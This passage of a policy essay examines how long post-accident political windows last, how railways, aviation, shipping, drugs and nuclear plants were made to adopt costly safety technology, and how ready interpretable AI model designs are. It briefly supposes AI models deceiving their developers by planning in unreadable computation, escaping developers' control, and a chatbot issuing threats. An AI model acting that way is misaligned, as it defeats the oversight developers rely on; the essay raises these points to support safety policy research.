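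These dates come only from successes, so we can't use them to calculate the length of a typical window. For every law that took 22 months, there may have been several bills that looked just as likely to pass after six months and then failed. Some of the intervals also span more than one event. The 15 months before the cyber reporting law, for example, included the pipeline attack and the invasion of Ukraine, so they may be the combined length of several shorter windows.

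Lavertu, who studies when Congress leaves decisions to agencies, observes that public attention after 2008 lasted long enough for the financial reform law to pass, but that Congress left many of its specifics to later rule-writing.

### Flood insurance

The best measurement of how long people keep paying for protection after a scare comes from American flood insurance. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners decide every year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and doesn't charge a household more because its home has flooded. A rise in purchases after a flood therefore means that people want more insurance at much the same price.

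Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, obtained the records of every policy in the country and matched them to floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. The main data cover 1990 to 2007 and 2,704 counties, 92 per cent of which had at least one such flood. He estimated

ln(takeup_ct) = Σ β_τ W_cτ + α_c + γ_st + ε_ct.

Here takeup_ct is the number of policies per person in community c in year t. W_cτ equals 1 if the community is τ years past a flood, so β_τ is roughly the percentage change in insurance in that year, compared with the year before the flood. α_c removes the effect of permanent features of the community, such as how much of it lies on a flood plain, and γ_st removes the effect of anything that affected the whole state that year. ε_ct is the error term. The method treats the year a flood hits a given community as random.

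Flood insurance take-up rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and peaked the year after at 9 per cent above its pre-flood level. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Estimates for other periods and for storm-prone coasts suggest the effect lasts three to five years.

Even three years is much longer than a news cycle. But the 9 per cent rise in policies is small, and most people who had no insurance before the flood still have none. Some buyers may have had little choice, because households that accept certain federal disaster aid must keep insurance afterwards.

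Flood insurance take-up also rose in communities that weren't flooded but shared a television market with one that was. The increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. Once Gallagher accounted for television, being physically close to the flood made little difference. An AI accident at one company might also make other companies' customers more cautious, if news coverage of it reached them.

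The fading is puzzling because flood maps and decades of records were available all along, and one more flood adds little to them. A perfectly informed homeowner would barely react to a flood and would not then forget it. Gallagher suggests that people either forget or move away and are replaced by newcomers who never saw the flood. The evidence on moving is mixed. Insurance take-up fell back faster in towns with growing populations, but counties with many new arrivals did not differ significantly from the rest. Governments and AI companies also lose people who remember past accidents. A regulator whose staff all joined after an accident may have to learn from documents why a rule exists.

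One remedy Gallagher mentions is to sell people multi-year or automatically renewing insurance right after a flood. A legal deadline can similarly bind companies to a safety rule after interest has faded. But developers might lose interest sooner than homeowners, because homeowners buy insurance to protect themselves, while a costly method mostly protects people other than the developer that adopts it.

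### Windows that stay open or come back

When a second flood hit the same town, insurance take-up rose and fell again. This is some evidence against Gwern's worry that people get used to warnings. Unlike the Bing chatbot's threats, which were never carried out, floods do harm every time, and people keep responding. They responded about equally to high-cost and low-cost floods. A series of moderately harmful AI incidents might therefore sustain demand better than a single large one.

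If windows recur, the length of any one matters less than the interval between them. A group that misses one opportunity can use the next if it has kept working, as the Californian earthquake engineers did. The risk is that officials make a small fix after each incident and never have a reason to consider the expensive method that would have prevented all the incidents.

Some windows may hardly close. In *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, Zahariadis contrasts ordinary windows, such as the one Lehman's bankruptcy opened in banking, with ones that cast a "long shadow", such as American national security since 2001. He expects the two to differ more in scope than in size, with long-shadow windows affecting a wider range of policy areas. The history fits this hypothesis fairly well. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, created the Department of Homeland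 Security in November 2002 and reorganised the intelligence agencies in December 2004, more than three years after the attacks. Immigration, air travel and banking rules also changed.

Security policy had advantages that AI safety may lack, including an enemy that kept attacking and a large budget with beneficiaries in every state. Even if an AI accident influenced policy for years, it might focus attention on the wrong problems. Officials who came to see AI mainly as a security matter could spend a decade demanding protection against theft and foreign rivals, and give little attention to whether the models do what their developers intend.

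Peters and Hogwood tested whether government activity returns to its old level after a burst of interest. They classified 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the founding, replacement or abolition of an agency, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had a clear peak, after which activity fell, but not to its old level. They compared activity before and after a peak in five areas and found that it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. Most changes came during the peak of public concern or just after it.

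The 66 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the five areas is education, which peaked in the 1970s, the last period in the table, so there are no later data to compare. The list omits housing, where activity fell after a peak in the 1940s. The periods also differ in length, with the 1930s column covering less than seven years and the 1970s column more than twelve. Per year, transport had fewer changes after its 1960s peak than before it. Defence, welfare and international affairs do show lasting increases, but the country had also become a superpower with a much larger government.

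The more useful finding is that changes shift over time from founding new bodies to replacing existing ones. In commerce, replacements were 38 per cent of the changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Once an agency exists, its staff and the people it serves have reasons to keep returning to the subject, and advocates of a new proposal no longer have to show that the government should be involved. So an AI accident that produced only a weak agency might still make a costly method easier to adopt later, though the agency might equally defend its existing weak rules.

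### Windows on a timetable

Kingdon thought some windows open predictably, such as when laws come up for renewal, governments write their annual budgets or elections are held. Howlett built on this and distinguished four types of window. Routine windows open with scheduled events. Discretionary windows open when a politician chooses to take up an issue, and spillover windows open when a window has already opened for a related issue. Random windows follow accidents and crises.

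In his Canadian data, mentions of all six issues rose around the speech from the throne, in which the government sets out its plans for a session of parliament. Five of the six were also linked to budgets. Total mentions tended to be high about six months before an election and again soon after one. Spillover was strong between the constitution and Native affairs, with a correlation of 0.52 in the same month, and weak between acid rain and nuclear power, at 0.10. Capital punishment was the only issue for which press coverage came clearly before parliamentary debate, by two months.

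Howlett found no evidence of random windows, but his test can't show that accidents don't open windows. If they didn't, the argument for pre-building would have a serious problem. He looked for regular cycles in the counts and reasoned that random events would produce a patternless series. But if a nuclear accident made members of parliament talk about reactors for six months, a little less each month, the counts in neighbouring months would resemble each other, and the series would look patterned even though the accident was unpredictable. Parliament also sits and rises on a calendar, so the counts for any issue will have some regular rhythm. The study does show that scheduled events matter, but not how much accidents do.

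A timetable is very useful for a costly method because researchers can plan for it. The Patriot Act's expiry date forced Congress to reconsider the surveillance powers whether or not a recent event had prompted a review. People promoting alignment methods could ask for an expiry date in any AI law that leaves those methods out, which would guarantee them another hearing.

A scheduled bill provides an opportunity to act without increasing demand for action. In a quiet year companies will object to a 20 per cent slowdown just as they did the year before. The most promising case is probably an accident that changes some legislators' minds, followed by the next scheduled bill, which they can vote on. The accident's effect then has to last only until that bill. Spillover also widens the choice of bills, since a method for monitoring AI agents might become law through a cybersecurity or financial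 regulation bill that has nothing to do with alignment.

### The estimates compared

| Kind of window | What the figure measures | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary attention in Canada | Monthly mentions of six issues | A third to a half of a burst left after one month | Calculated from Howlett's correlations |
| New government | Time available for major changes | 6–9 months | The Friedmans' judgement |
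| New US president | Share of votes in Congress that the president wins | 88 per cent at first, 74 per cent by the third hundred days | Dominguez's vote counts |
| New US president | Time with approval above 55 per cent | 26 months on average up to Nixon, 7 from Ford to George W. Bush | Gallup polls |
| Crisis followed by a law | Time from the event to the law | 18 days to 22 months | Dates of selected successes |
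| Flood | Extra insurance purchases | 9 years, or 3–5 in other estimates | Gallagher's insurance records |
| Burst of government reorganisation | Changes to federal agencies | Peaks visible only by decade | Peters and Hogwood's count |

The short figures cover how long people discuss an event, while the long ones cover how long people and governments keep acting once they have decided to act. For passing a law that requires a costly method after one accident, a few weeks to about two years seems the most defensible range. Agencies may then take longer still to write the details. The claim that windows are too short for new development is therefore plausible for methods that need several years of work, but doubtful for those that need only a few months.

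None of these figures comes from AI policy, where windows could be shorter or longer. They could be shorter because an AI company can release a fix the same afternoon and declare the problem solved, while a town can't rebuild collapsed schools that quickly. Each new model also gives journalists something else to write about. Windows could be longer because AI incidents will probably recur more often than earthquakes, and people who use a system every day have a continuing reason to care whether it is safe.

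Companies may also act on a different schedule from legislatures. A developer frightened by its own accident could adopt a costly method in a week, without a hearing or a vote, and abandon it just as quietly when a rival releases a better product. To measure how long such a window lasts, researchers would need to know when each company started and stopped using its safeguards, and few companies publish this.

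## Costly safety technologies required after accidents

Railways, airlines and shipping companies leave a better record of their safeguards than AI companies do. For several expensive safety technologies, records show how developed the technology was when an accident happened, who had objected to the cost, when a law passed and when the equipment was working. These technologies are the closest historical parallels to a costly alignment method, because operators had mostly declined to adopt them until a government required it.

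### Train control after Chatsworth

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on. The crash killed 25 people and injured more than 100. The driver had been texting. Thirty-four days later President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if it is about to pass a stop signal, take a curve too fast or enter a work zone. The requirement applied to main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals.

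The Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015) traces the idea of positive train control to 1922, when regulators ordered railroads to install automatic controls on some passenger routes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began asking for train control after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. In the 1980s the industry developed two radio-based systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, both worked on lines that already had signals, but the industry decided they would cost too much to deploy nationwide. By 2008 Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, was using train control on parts of its busiest line, and a freight railroad was testing another version.

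Regulators had also objected to the cost. In 1998 the rail regulator responded to a call for compulsory train control on passenger lines by warning that the expense might make operators cut services, pushing passengers onto less safe transport. In 2004 it told Congress that the costs outweighed the direct safety benefits. *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the regulator's estimate for the eventual rule as $13.2 billion in costs over 20 years against $674 million in benefits, a ratio of about twenty to one. The benefits were small because most people who die on American railways are trespassers or are hit at road crossings, and train control does not prevent those deaths. The regulator had estimated that train control would have saved about seven lives a year between 1987 and 1997.

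Congress required it anyway, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2010) later described the law as a decision that safety warranted the systems "despite the implementation costs".

Train control was already well past the agenda stage before the Chatsworth crash, which helps explain how a law imposing billions in costs on a powerful industry could pass faster than the Patriot Act. In 2007, two years after a collision in South Carolina released chlorine and killed nine people, the House passed a bill requiring train control. The Senate passed a narrower one on 1 August 2008, six weeks before Chatsworth. The House wanted the systems working by the end of 2014 and the Senate by the end of 2018, and negotiators were still reconciling the bills when the trains collided. The final law set a 2015 deadline and removed the House's provision for extensions. Chatsworth probably hurried the negotiators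 and pushed them towards the stricter version.

The technology was much less ready than the bill. A full system needed more than 20 major components, and it had to work when locomotives ran on other railroads' tracks. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reports that some components existed in some form before 2008, but nobody had designed or tested them for this purpose or for use with so many other components.

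Nobody had a good idea of the cost, either. Resor, Smith and Patel reported an earlier estimate of $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion for 99,000 miles of the largest freight railroads' routes. The U.S. Department of Transportation later put the industry's spending at more than $14 billion for a much smaller network, with annual running costs of 15 to 20 per cent of that amount. The earlier estimate also included benefits of at least $2.2 billion a year, which would have made train control an excellent investment. Much of the expected gain depended on a more advanced version that tracks every train continuously, so that a railroad can run more of them. The railroads chose a simpler version, partly to save money and partly to meet a deadline, and it brought them little or no commercial benefit. The deadline therefore helped make the net cost of the technology higher than engineers had hoped.

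The requirement was then narrowed and delayed. The railroads' trade association sued over the rules for exempting lines, and the settlement led to a cut in the track covered, from about 70,000 miles to 60,000. In 2012 the Senate passed a bill allowing delays and a House committee approved another, but neither delay became law. By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed expected to finish between one and five years late. Congress was being told that no railroad could comply and that many were considering halting operations (U.S. Senate, 2018). That May, an Amtrak train had derailed in Philadelphia on track without working train control, killing eight people. Congress still extended the deadline in October to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the hardware and acquired the radio spectrum.

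Planetizen (2019) reported that only four of the 41 rail systems met the 2018 deadline. On 29 December 2020, twelve years after the Chatsworth crash and two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that train control was operating on all 57,536 required miles. The federal government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

### Collision avoidance after Cerritos

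On 31 August 1986, an Aeromexico airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, also in the Los Angeles area, killing 82 people. FlightGlobal links the collision to Congress's decision to require a collision avoidance system called TCAS II on airliners with more than 30 seats. TCAS II detects the radar transponders of nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision may be less than about 25 seconds away. The House had a bill by March 1987, according to the Congressional Record's *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Act*, and the requirement became law on 30 December, sixteen months after the collision.

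The Office of Technology Assessment's *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989) describes thirty years of earlier work on devices to prevent midair collisions. Airlines began looking for one after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. In the early 1970s the aviation regulator evaluated three privately developed systems, but each protected an aircraft only from others carrying the same equipment. Engineers solved this problem by using the transponders that most aircraft already carried for air traffic control, so an airline that bought the new device would be safer immediately, even if nobody else bought one. The regulator adopted the approach in 1981, paid for prototypes and began trials on two Piedmont Airlines jets that November.

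James Pope, who supported one of the older systems, disagreed with the choice of this device and accused the regulator of letting about 770 people die in collisions that it could have prevented. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) says that auditors investigated his allegations twice and found no basis for them. GAO's *Air Safety* (1986) had concluded that the older systems needed more work before they could be used nationally. Inventors of competing alignment methods will probably have similar disputes, and after an accident officials may have to decide quickly which methods are ready.

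The regulator estimated that equipping large airliners with the device would cost $583 million over 15 years. The benefits were hard to estimate because large airliners had so rarely collided. Statisticians used a record of two recent collisions to forecast between two and seven over the next 15 years, which put the benefits between $207 million and $724 million. The cost could therefore be nearly three times the benefits or somewhat less than them. The regulator added that the calculation was not meant to justify the rule, because Congress had already decided the matter.

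Airlines objected more to the legal deadline, the end of 1991, than to the device itself. Of the 70 people and organisations that commented on the regulator's proposal, 35 raised the timetable, and only one wanted it shorter. The airlines had a decent argument, because nobody knew how pilots and controllers would respond once thousands of aircraft carried devices that issued instructions. United Airlines had flown the device for 2,066 hours on two aircraft, and the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that no more than two equipped airliners had ever been in the air at once. In the worst case, airlines would equip their whole fleets and then discover a fault that meant modifying every unit.

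A simple extension would have made this worse, since airlines would have waited until the last few months to buy. The advisers instead proposed a later final deadline and an early partial one. Between 15 and 30 per cent of the fleet would carry the device by December 1990, and everyone would learn from the results. Congress amended the requirement in *Public Law 101-236* (1989), in a section on installing and evaluating the systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (1994) records the phased schedule that followed, with full compliance by 30 December 1993. The industry used the two-year delay to find faults.

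Some faults took longer to appear. In the 1980s one manufacturer told the regulator that the device would be effective only if pilots were required to follow its instructions, but the regulator disagreed. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The device had told one crew to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend. International rules now require pilots to follow the device. Engineers also revised its software, and Chludzinski (2009) evaluated the new version about fifteen years after American airlines finished installing the original.

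### Double hulls after the Exxon Valdez

Double hulls needed the least invention. A double-hulled tanker has a second steel skin inside the first, so a rock can tear the outer one without reaching the oil. Shipyards were already building chemical carriers, gas carriers and some oil tankers this way. The United States had proposed double bottoms, a partial version, at international conferences in 1973 and 1978, and other countries rejected them both times. Shipowners and oil companies objected to the cost and argued that explosive gas could collect between the hulls, and that a damaged ship might take on water and be harder to refloat.

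The Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, almost seventeen months later. The law required new tankers to have double hulls. Existing single-hulled ships had to leave American waters between 1995 and 2010, depending on their age and size, with exceptions until 2015 for some ships, including those that unloaded offshore. The law also settled a dispute in Congress over liability for spills that had lasted about fifteen years.

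The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) put the extra cost of building a double-hulled ship at 9 to 17 per cent, which is of the same order as the slowdown in the staged-approval example. Brown and Savage concluded in *The Economics of Double-Hulled Tankers* (1996) that the costs would exceed the expected benefits. A second hull would have reduced the spill but not prevented the accident. An alignment method may therefore be required after an accident without addressing its cause, if it would clearly have limited the damage.

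This deadline held better than the railroads' did, though the full change took a quarter of a century. Owners had time to use many of their ships for most of their working lives, and new ships complied from the start, so the whole industry was never late at once. Other countries then adopted the requirement, beginning with an international agreement in 1992, and brought the dates forward after the tankers Erika and Prestige broke up off France and Spain in 1999 and 2002. Congress, by contrast, loosened the train-control rule even after the Philadelphia derailment.

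### The drug bill that thalidomide rescued

The 1962 American drug law shows that a scandal can lead to a remedy only loosely related to it. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 because he thought medicines were too expensive. His 1961 bill would have limited drug patents and made manufacturers prove that new drugs worked. The existing law, passed in 1938, required proof only of safety. The drug companies fought the bill, and by June 1962 Kefauver's colleagues on the Senate Judiciary Committee had badly weakened it.

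On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. President Kennedy signed a strengthened bill on 10 October, twelve weeks later.

Thalidomide was an effective but dangerous sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the American market by using the 1938 law to demand better evidence of safety. The new law tightened the safety rules, but its most important provision, which required proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide. Kefauver's limits on patents, which were more directly connected with prices, did not pass. So a scandal can help pass a prepared proposal about something else, provided that both seem to belong to the same general problem and a bill is already in Congress. Supporters of a method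 for detecting deceptive models might get it into a law passed after an AI-assisted cyberattack, though they could equally lose the part they care about most.

The costly method here was the controlled clinical trial, in which researchers give some patients the drug and compare them with others who do not get it. The method was already available, since British researchers had published a famous randomised trial of an antibiotic in 1948, but companies had sold many drugs based on doctors' testimonials. The law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but left the regulator to define them, and the regulator did not do so in detail until 1970.

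Drugs already on sale were a harder problem. Manufacturers had two years to show that products approved since 1938 worked. The regulator had too few staff to check thousands of products, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. Companies went to court, and the Supreme Court upheld the regulator's approach in 1973. By 1984 the regulator had dealt with most of some 3,400 products and found about 30 per cent of them ineffective. Patients had been paying for these for two decades after the law passed. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that requiring proof that new drugs worked had cut their number by more than half and left patients worse off. Other economists have disputed this.

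### Filtered vents after Fukushima

In March 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan after a tsunami cut their power. When a reactor core melts, operators may have to release steam and gas to stop the containment building around it from bursting. A filtered vent passes this gas through water or another filter that traps most of the radioactive particles. Filtered vents were already a finished technology by the standards of the other cases. Sweden had installed them at its plants in the 1980s, after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, and several other European countries had followed after Chernobyl.

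In November 2012 the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended ordering filtered vents at 31 American reactors with containment designs similar or closely related to Fukushima's. They estimated the cost at roughly $15 million a reactor. The industry opposed a general order and preferred to let each plant choose how to hold back radioactive material, for example by spraying or flooding the containment with water. In March 2013 the commissioners ordered vents that would work during a meltdown. They sent the question of filters for further study and dropped it in August 2015.

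Their reasoning began with a rule about existing plants. Unless a measure is necessary for adequate protection of the public, the commission may impose it only if it brings a substantial increase in safety and the benefits justify the cost. The expected benefit of a filter is roughly

f × T × H,

where f is the chance per year of an accident in which the filter would matter, T is the number of years the reactor will keep running, and H is the harm the filter would prevent, in dollars. Suppose f is 1 in 50,000 and T is 20 years. The chance that the filter is ever needed is then 1 in 2,500, and a $15 million filter pays for itself only if it would prevent at least $37.5 billion of harm. But five commercial reactors had melted down worldwide in about 15,000 years of combined operation, or 1 in 3,000 per year. With that figure the filter has to prevent only about $2.3 billion of harm, which is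 easy to imagine near an American city.

Engineers can argue for either number. The worldwide record includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design that no American company would have built, and American plants had added pumps and generators since Fukushima. But the engineering estimates depend on analysts having thought of everything that could go wrong. The staff conceded that the benefits they could express in money did not cover the cost. They relied on the uncertainty of the estimates and on the principle that containment should still protect people after other defences have failed. According to the later analysis, the risk to any individual was already so far below the commission's safety goal that no filter could substantially improve safety.

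The same cost-benefit test would have stopped train control, where the estimated costs were about twenty times the benefits, and it could have stopped collision avoidance. Congress required both technologies before the agencies compared costs and benefits. An AI agency with a duty like the nuclear commission's would have to multiply a tiny, disputed probability by an enormous loss, and companies could block most costly methods by disputing the probability. Supporters of staged approval would therefore do better to get the requirement written into law than to accept a general duty and hope for a strict rule.

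The cases differed in more than who made the decision. Fukushima was on the other side of the Pacific, and no American had died. The companies that owned the containments at risk had also just agreed to spend heavily on other equipment.

The aviation regulator also refused to require child seats, even though the technology was already mature. After an infant on a parent's lap died in a 1989 crash in Iowa, accident investigators repeatedly asked for a rule that babies on aircraft have their own restraints. The regulator finally declined in 2005, reasoning that families who had to buy another ticket would drive instead and that more people would die on the roads. The rail regulator had made a similar argument in 1998.

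### Whether the technology had to be finished

| Technology | State when the accident happened | Cost | From event to law | First deadline | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train control | Partial systems and pilots; no complete national system | $13.2 billion, against $0.7 billion in benefits, over 20 years | 34 days | End of 2015 | December 2020 |
| Collision avoidance | Prototypes flown in airline service | $583 million, against $207–724 million, over 15 years | 16 months | End of 1991 | December 1993 |
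| Double hulls | In use on some ships | 9–17 per cent more to build | 17 months | 1995–2010, some ships to 2015 | At once for new ships, 2015 for the last old ones |
| Proof that drugs work | Trials established in research, uncommon in industry | Expensive trials and fewer new drugs | 12 weeks from the news report | 1964 for older drugs | Review of older drugs mostly finished by 1984 |
| Filtered vents | In use in several European countries | About $15 million a reactor | No requirement | None | Not required |

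Congress acted before the technology was finished, and it legislated fastest on the least developed of the five. Regulators rejected one that had been working in Europe for a quarter of a century. When the aviation regulator extended its rule to aircraft with 10 to 30 seats, it required a simpler device that no manufacturer had yet built, and allowed six years. Legislators seem to have needed a device they could name, some evidence that it worked somewhere, and a respected body that had been asking for it. Accident investigators, for example, had been asking for train control for 39 years.

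This weakens the usual argument for pre-building, which assumes that developers have to finish a method before the window closes. If a legislature can require an unfinished method and set a deadline, engineers can do the expensive part of the work afterwards with the industry's money, and a₀ is higher than the argument assumes. The window, which seems to last from a few weeks to two years, would only have to be long enough to pass the law, and development could take another decade.

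But each of these technologies had decades of prototypes, trials and failed proposals behind it, and nobody knows whether Congress would have required train control in 2008 without the experiments of the 1980s. Developing a method as far as a convincing demonstration probably helps to get it required, and developing it further probably means it protects people sooner. Airlines had been flying prototypes before Cerritos and finished installing the technology seven years after it, while the railroads had no complete national system to copy and took twelve. The difference may have other causes, since equipping an aircraft is easier than equipping 57,536 miles of track, but GAO's account of missing components suggests that readiness was a large part of it.

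A twelve-year delay is tolerable for a hazard that kills seven people a year. The same delay would make a safety method useless for AI models that companies replace every few months, so having methods developed beyond the demonstration stage may matter much more in AI than it did on the railways.

### What happened after the laws passed

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to reforms after the publicity ends. Patashnik found that passing a law does less to secure a reform than people assume. His best-known example of erosion is the American tax reform of 1986, which closed loopholes in return for lower rates. Nobody had organised to defend it, and later Congresses restored many of the loopholes. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and the airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition.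 In Patashnik's view, a reform survives when it destroys the arrangements its opponents would use to reverse it, or when firms invest so much in the new rules that they would lose by going back.

His cases are mostly reforms of taxes, subsidies and markets, but the idea fits safety devices well. A shipowner who had paid for double hulls wanted single-hulled rivals out of service. Makers of collision avoidance equipment had invested in expectation of more than 6,000 orders, so they had strong reason to resist an open-ended delay. Train control had fewer such defenders, because almost every railroad was late and one that finished early gained little while its neighbours' locomotives could not use the system. An AI rule that lets one developer comply early and benefit from it should be harder to undo than one that depends on all developers finishing together.

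A deadline can also keep a requirement in force after the policy window closes, although the date itself may be pushed back. Supporters of train control had to win a vote to get anything until October 2008, when the requirement became law. After that, the railroads had to win a vote if they wanted to miss the deadline without breaking the law. They failed in 2012, and in 2015 they won more time but not a repeal. By then the window that Chatsworth had opened must have been closed for years.

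The 2015 deadline failed partly because the penalty was too large to use. If railroads had stopped their trains on 1 January 2016, commuters would have blamed Congress as much as the railroads. A government that threatened to switch off every leading AI model because all the developers had missed a deadline would be in the same position. The later deadline worked better. It had intermediate conditions, and a railroad could get the last two years only by showing that its hardware was in place. GAO had found that until 2015 the regulator did not collect enough information to follow each railroad's progress. When Congress wrote the train control law, it could have copied the phased schedule for collision avoidance, which was then nearly twenty years old.

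Lobbying and extensions caused moderate losses for train control and collision avoidance. Train control lost about a seventh of its mileage and was delayed five years. During that delay, two trains crashed in Washington State and South Carolina on track where installation was unfinished, killing five people. Collision avoidance was delayed two years, which probably led to a better system. The loss was far greater for old drugs, because companies could keep selling a product while they argued about it and so made money from every year of argument. AI developers would be in the same position if a law let them keep running existing models until a regulator had ruled on each one.

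Safety equipment can also fail after it is installed. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2013 crash in Spain that killed 79 people. Investigators found that the operator had turned off a malfunctioning train control system. In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) proposed stricter limits on running trains while such a system is out of service, because existing rules did not adequately cover temporary failures and repairs.

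### How far the parallel goes

Most of these technologies were added to machines that hardly changed. Locomotives were much the same in 2020 as in 2008, so twelve years of engineering did not go to waste. The next AI model may need a different alignment method, and a law that names today's method could require something useless by its deadline. The drug law is a better guide in this respect because it specified the kind of evidence companies must produce about any new product, and regulators still use it more than sixty years later.

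Officials could also count the accidents. The safety board listed 145 railway accidents over 46 years, with 300 deaths, that train control would have prevented. GAO's 1988 briefing *Air Safety* counted 329 mid-air collisions in twelve years, 29 of them involving commercial carriers. Legislators could see from these lists what they would get for the money, even when it was not very much. Nobody can draw up such a list for an AI system that escapes its developers' control, but supporters of a given method can and should keep a list of the smaller failures it would have caught.

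The more serious weakness is selection bias, which also affects the examples offered for Friedman's claim. People remember Chatsworth and Cerritos because laws followed, so four adoptions and two refusals can't show how often accidents lead to requirements. A proper test would cover every expensive measure on the accident investigators' list of most-wanted improvements, which dates from 1990, and compare how developed each was when the next relevant accident happened with whether it became compulsory. The list is public, and somebody could do this in a few months.

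## Whether an alignment method can be kept ready

An alignment method needs much more preparation than a bill to be ready. Engineers must have shown that it works on the most capable current models, not only on the models its inventors used. They also need to know what it costs, and to have code that runs on a company's systems and staff who can operate it. Outsiders need a test that shows whether the method is working, because otherwise they couldn't check a company's claim to have adopted it.

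The best recent measurements of what costly methods require come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and formal verification, which tries to prove that a system can't misbehave. Neither field yet has a method that meets all these conditions.

### Models built to be understood

Training sets a language model's billions of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. Nobody designs the result, and people struggle to understand it. Most interpretability researchers try to explain a finished model. A more expensive approach is to train a model that is easier to explain.

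Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models with most of the weights forced to zero, because a neuron with only a few connections is much easier to trace. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

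The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on twenty simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed every part the model didn't need. The remaining part was about a sixteenth the size of its equivalent in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. In the quotation task, one neuron detects that a quotation has begun, another registers whether the mark was single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text. When the researchers disabled only the parts they had identified for a task, the model could no longer do it properly.

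They also used their explanations to predict the model's mistakes. In a task about nested brackets, they saw that the model averaged a signal over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. This is close to the kind of understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares say NASA's engineers have and AI developers lack.

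A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the ordinary model cost $100 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and every answer would cost more by a similar factor. Gao and colleagues call it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way, but they released their code and models, and other researchers have built on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes the training as much more expensive than usual, and says it is hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

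Other designs are cheaper. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) pass information through a bottleneck at each layer instead of restricting the weights. Only a few of a very large number of possible features can be active in the bottleneck at once. Their design calculates each feature when it is needed, whereas earlier bottleneck designs had to store a huge dictionary of features in memory. They estimate that a model of this kind with 1.3 billion parameters (roughly, weights) costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary one. It needed training on 20 billion tokens, or fragments of words, to match an ordinary model trained on 3 billion.

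*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with still lower overhead, Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, information passes through a layer of concepts, many of them labelled from a library of more than 33,000. A user can see how much each concept contributed and turn it up or down. The model scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the overhead of the concept layer did not grow with model size.

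The extra compute needed for an interpretable model appears to have fallen from at least a hundred times the normal amount to almost none in nine months, but the later methods reveal less of the model's computation. Gao and colleagues could follow individual connections from input to output. Mack and colleagues can see which features pass through each layer, but not how one set of features produces the next. Steerling's concept layer comes after an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, so it can show that a concept influenced an answer but not how the transformer arrived at that concept. If a model were planning to deceive its developers, it could do the planning in the part that nobody can read. Tracing individual connections is the most useful method against that danger, but it also takes the most compute.

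The tradeoffs are also hard to compare because the three groups measured interpretability differently. Gao and colleagues counted connections, and concede that this doesn't capture everything people mean by interpretability. Madsen and colleagues devised four measures. Mack and colleagues observe that researchers use even the word "feature" in at least three senses. A regulator who wanted to require a certain level of interpretability would have no agreed way to specify it.

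### Mathematical guarantees

Testing can show that a system behaved well on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification aims to cover all of them. A verifier asks whether any input x exists for which

P(x) and Q(N(x))

are both true. P picks out the inputs that could occur, N(x) is the network's output for that input, and Q picks out the unsafe outputs. If no such x exists, the network can't fail in that particular way.

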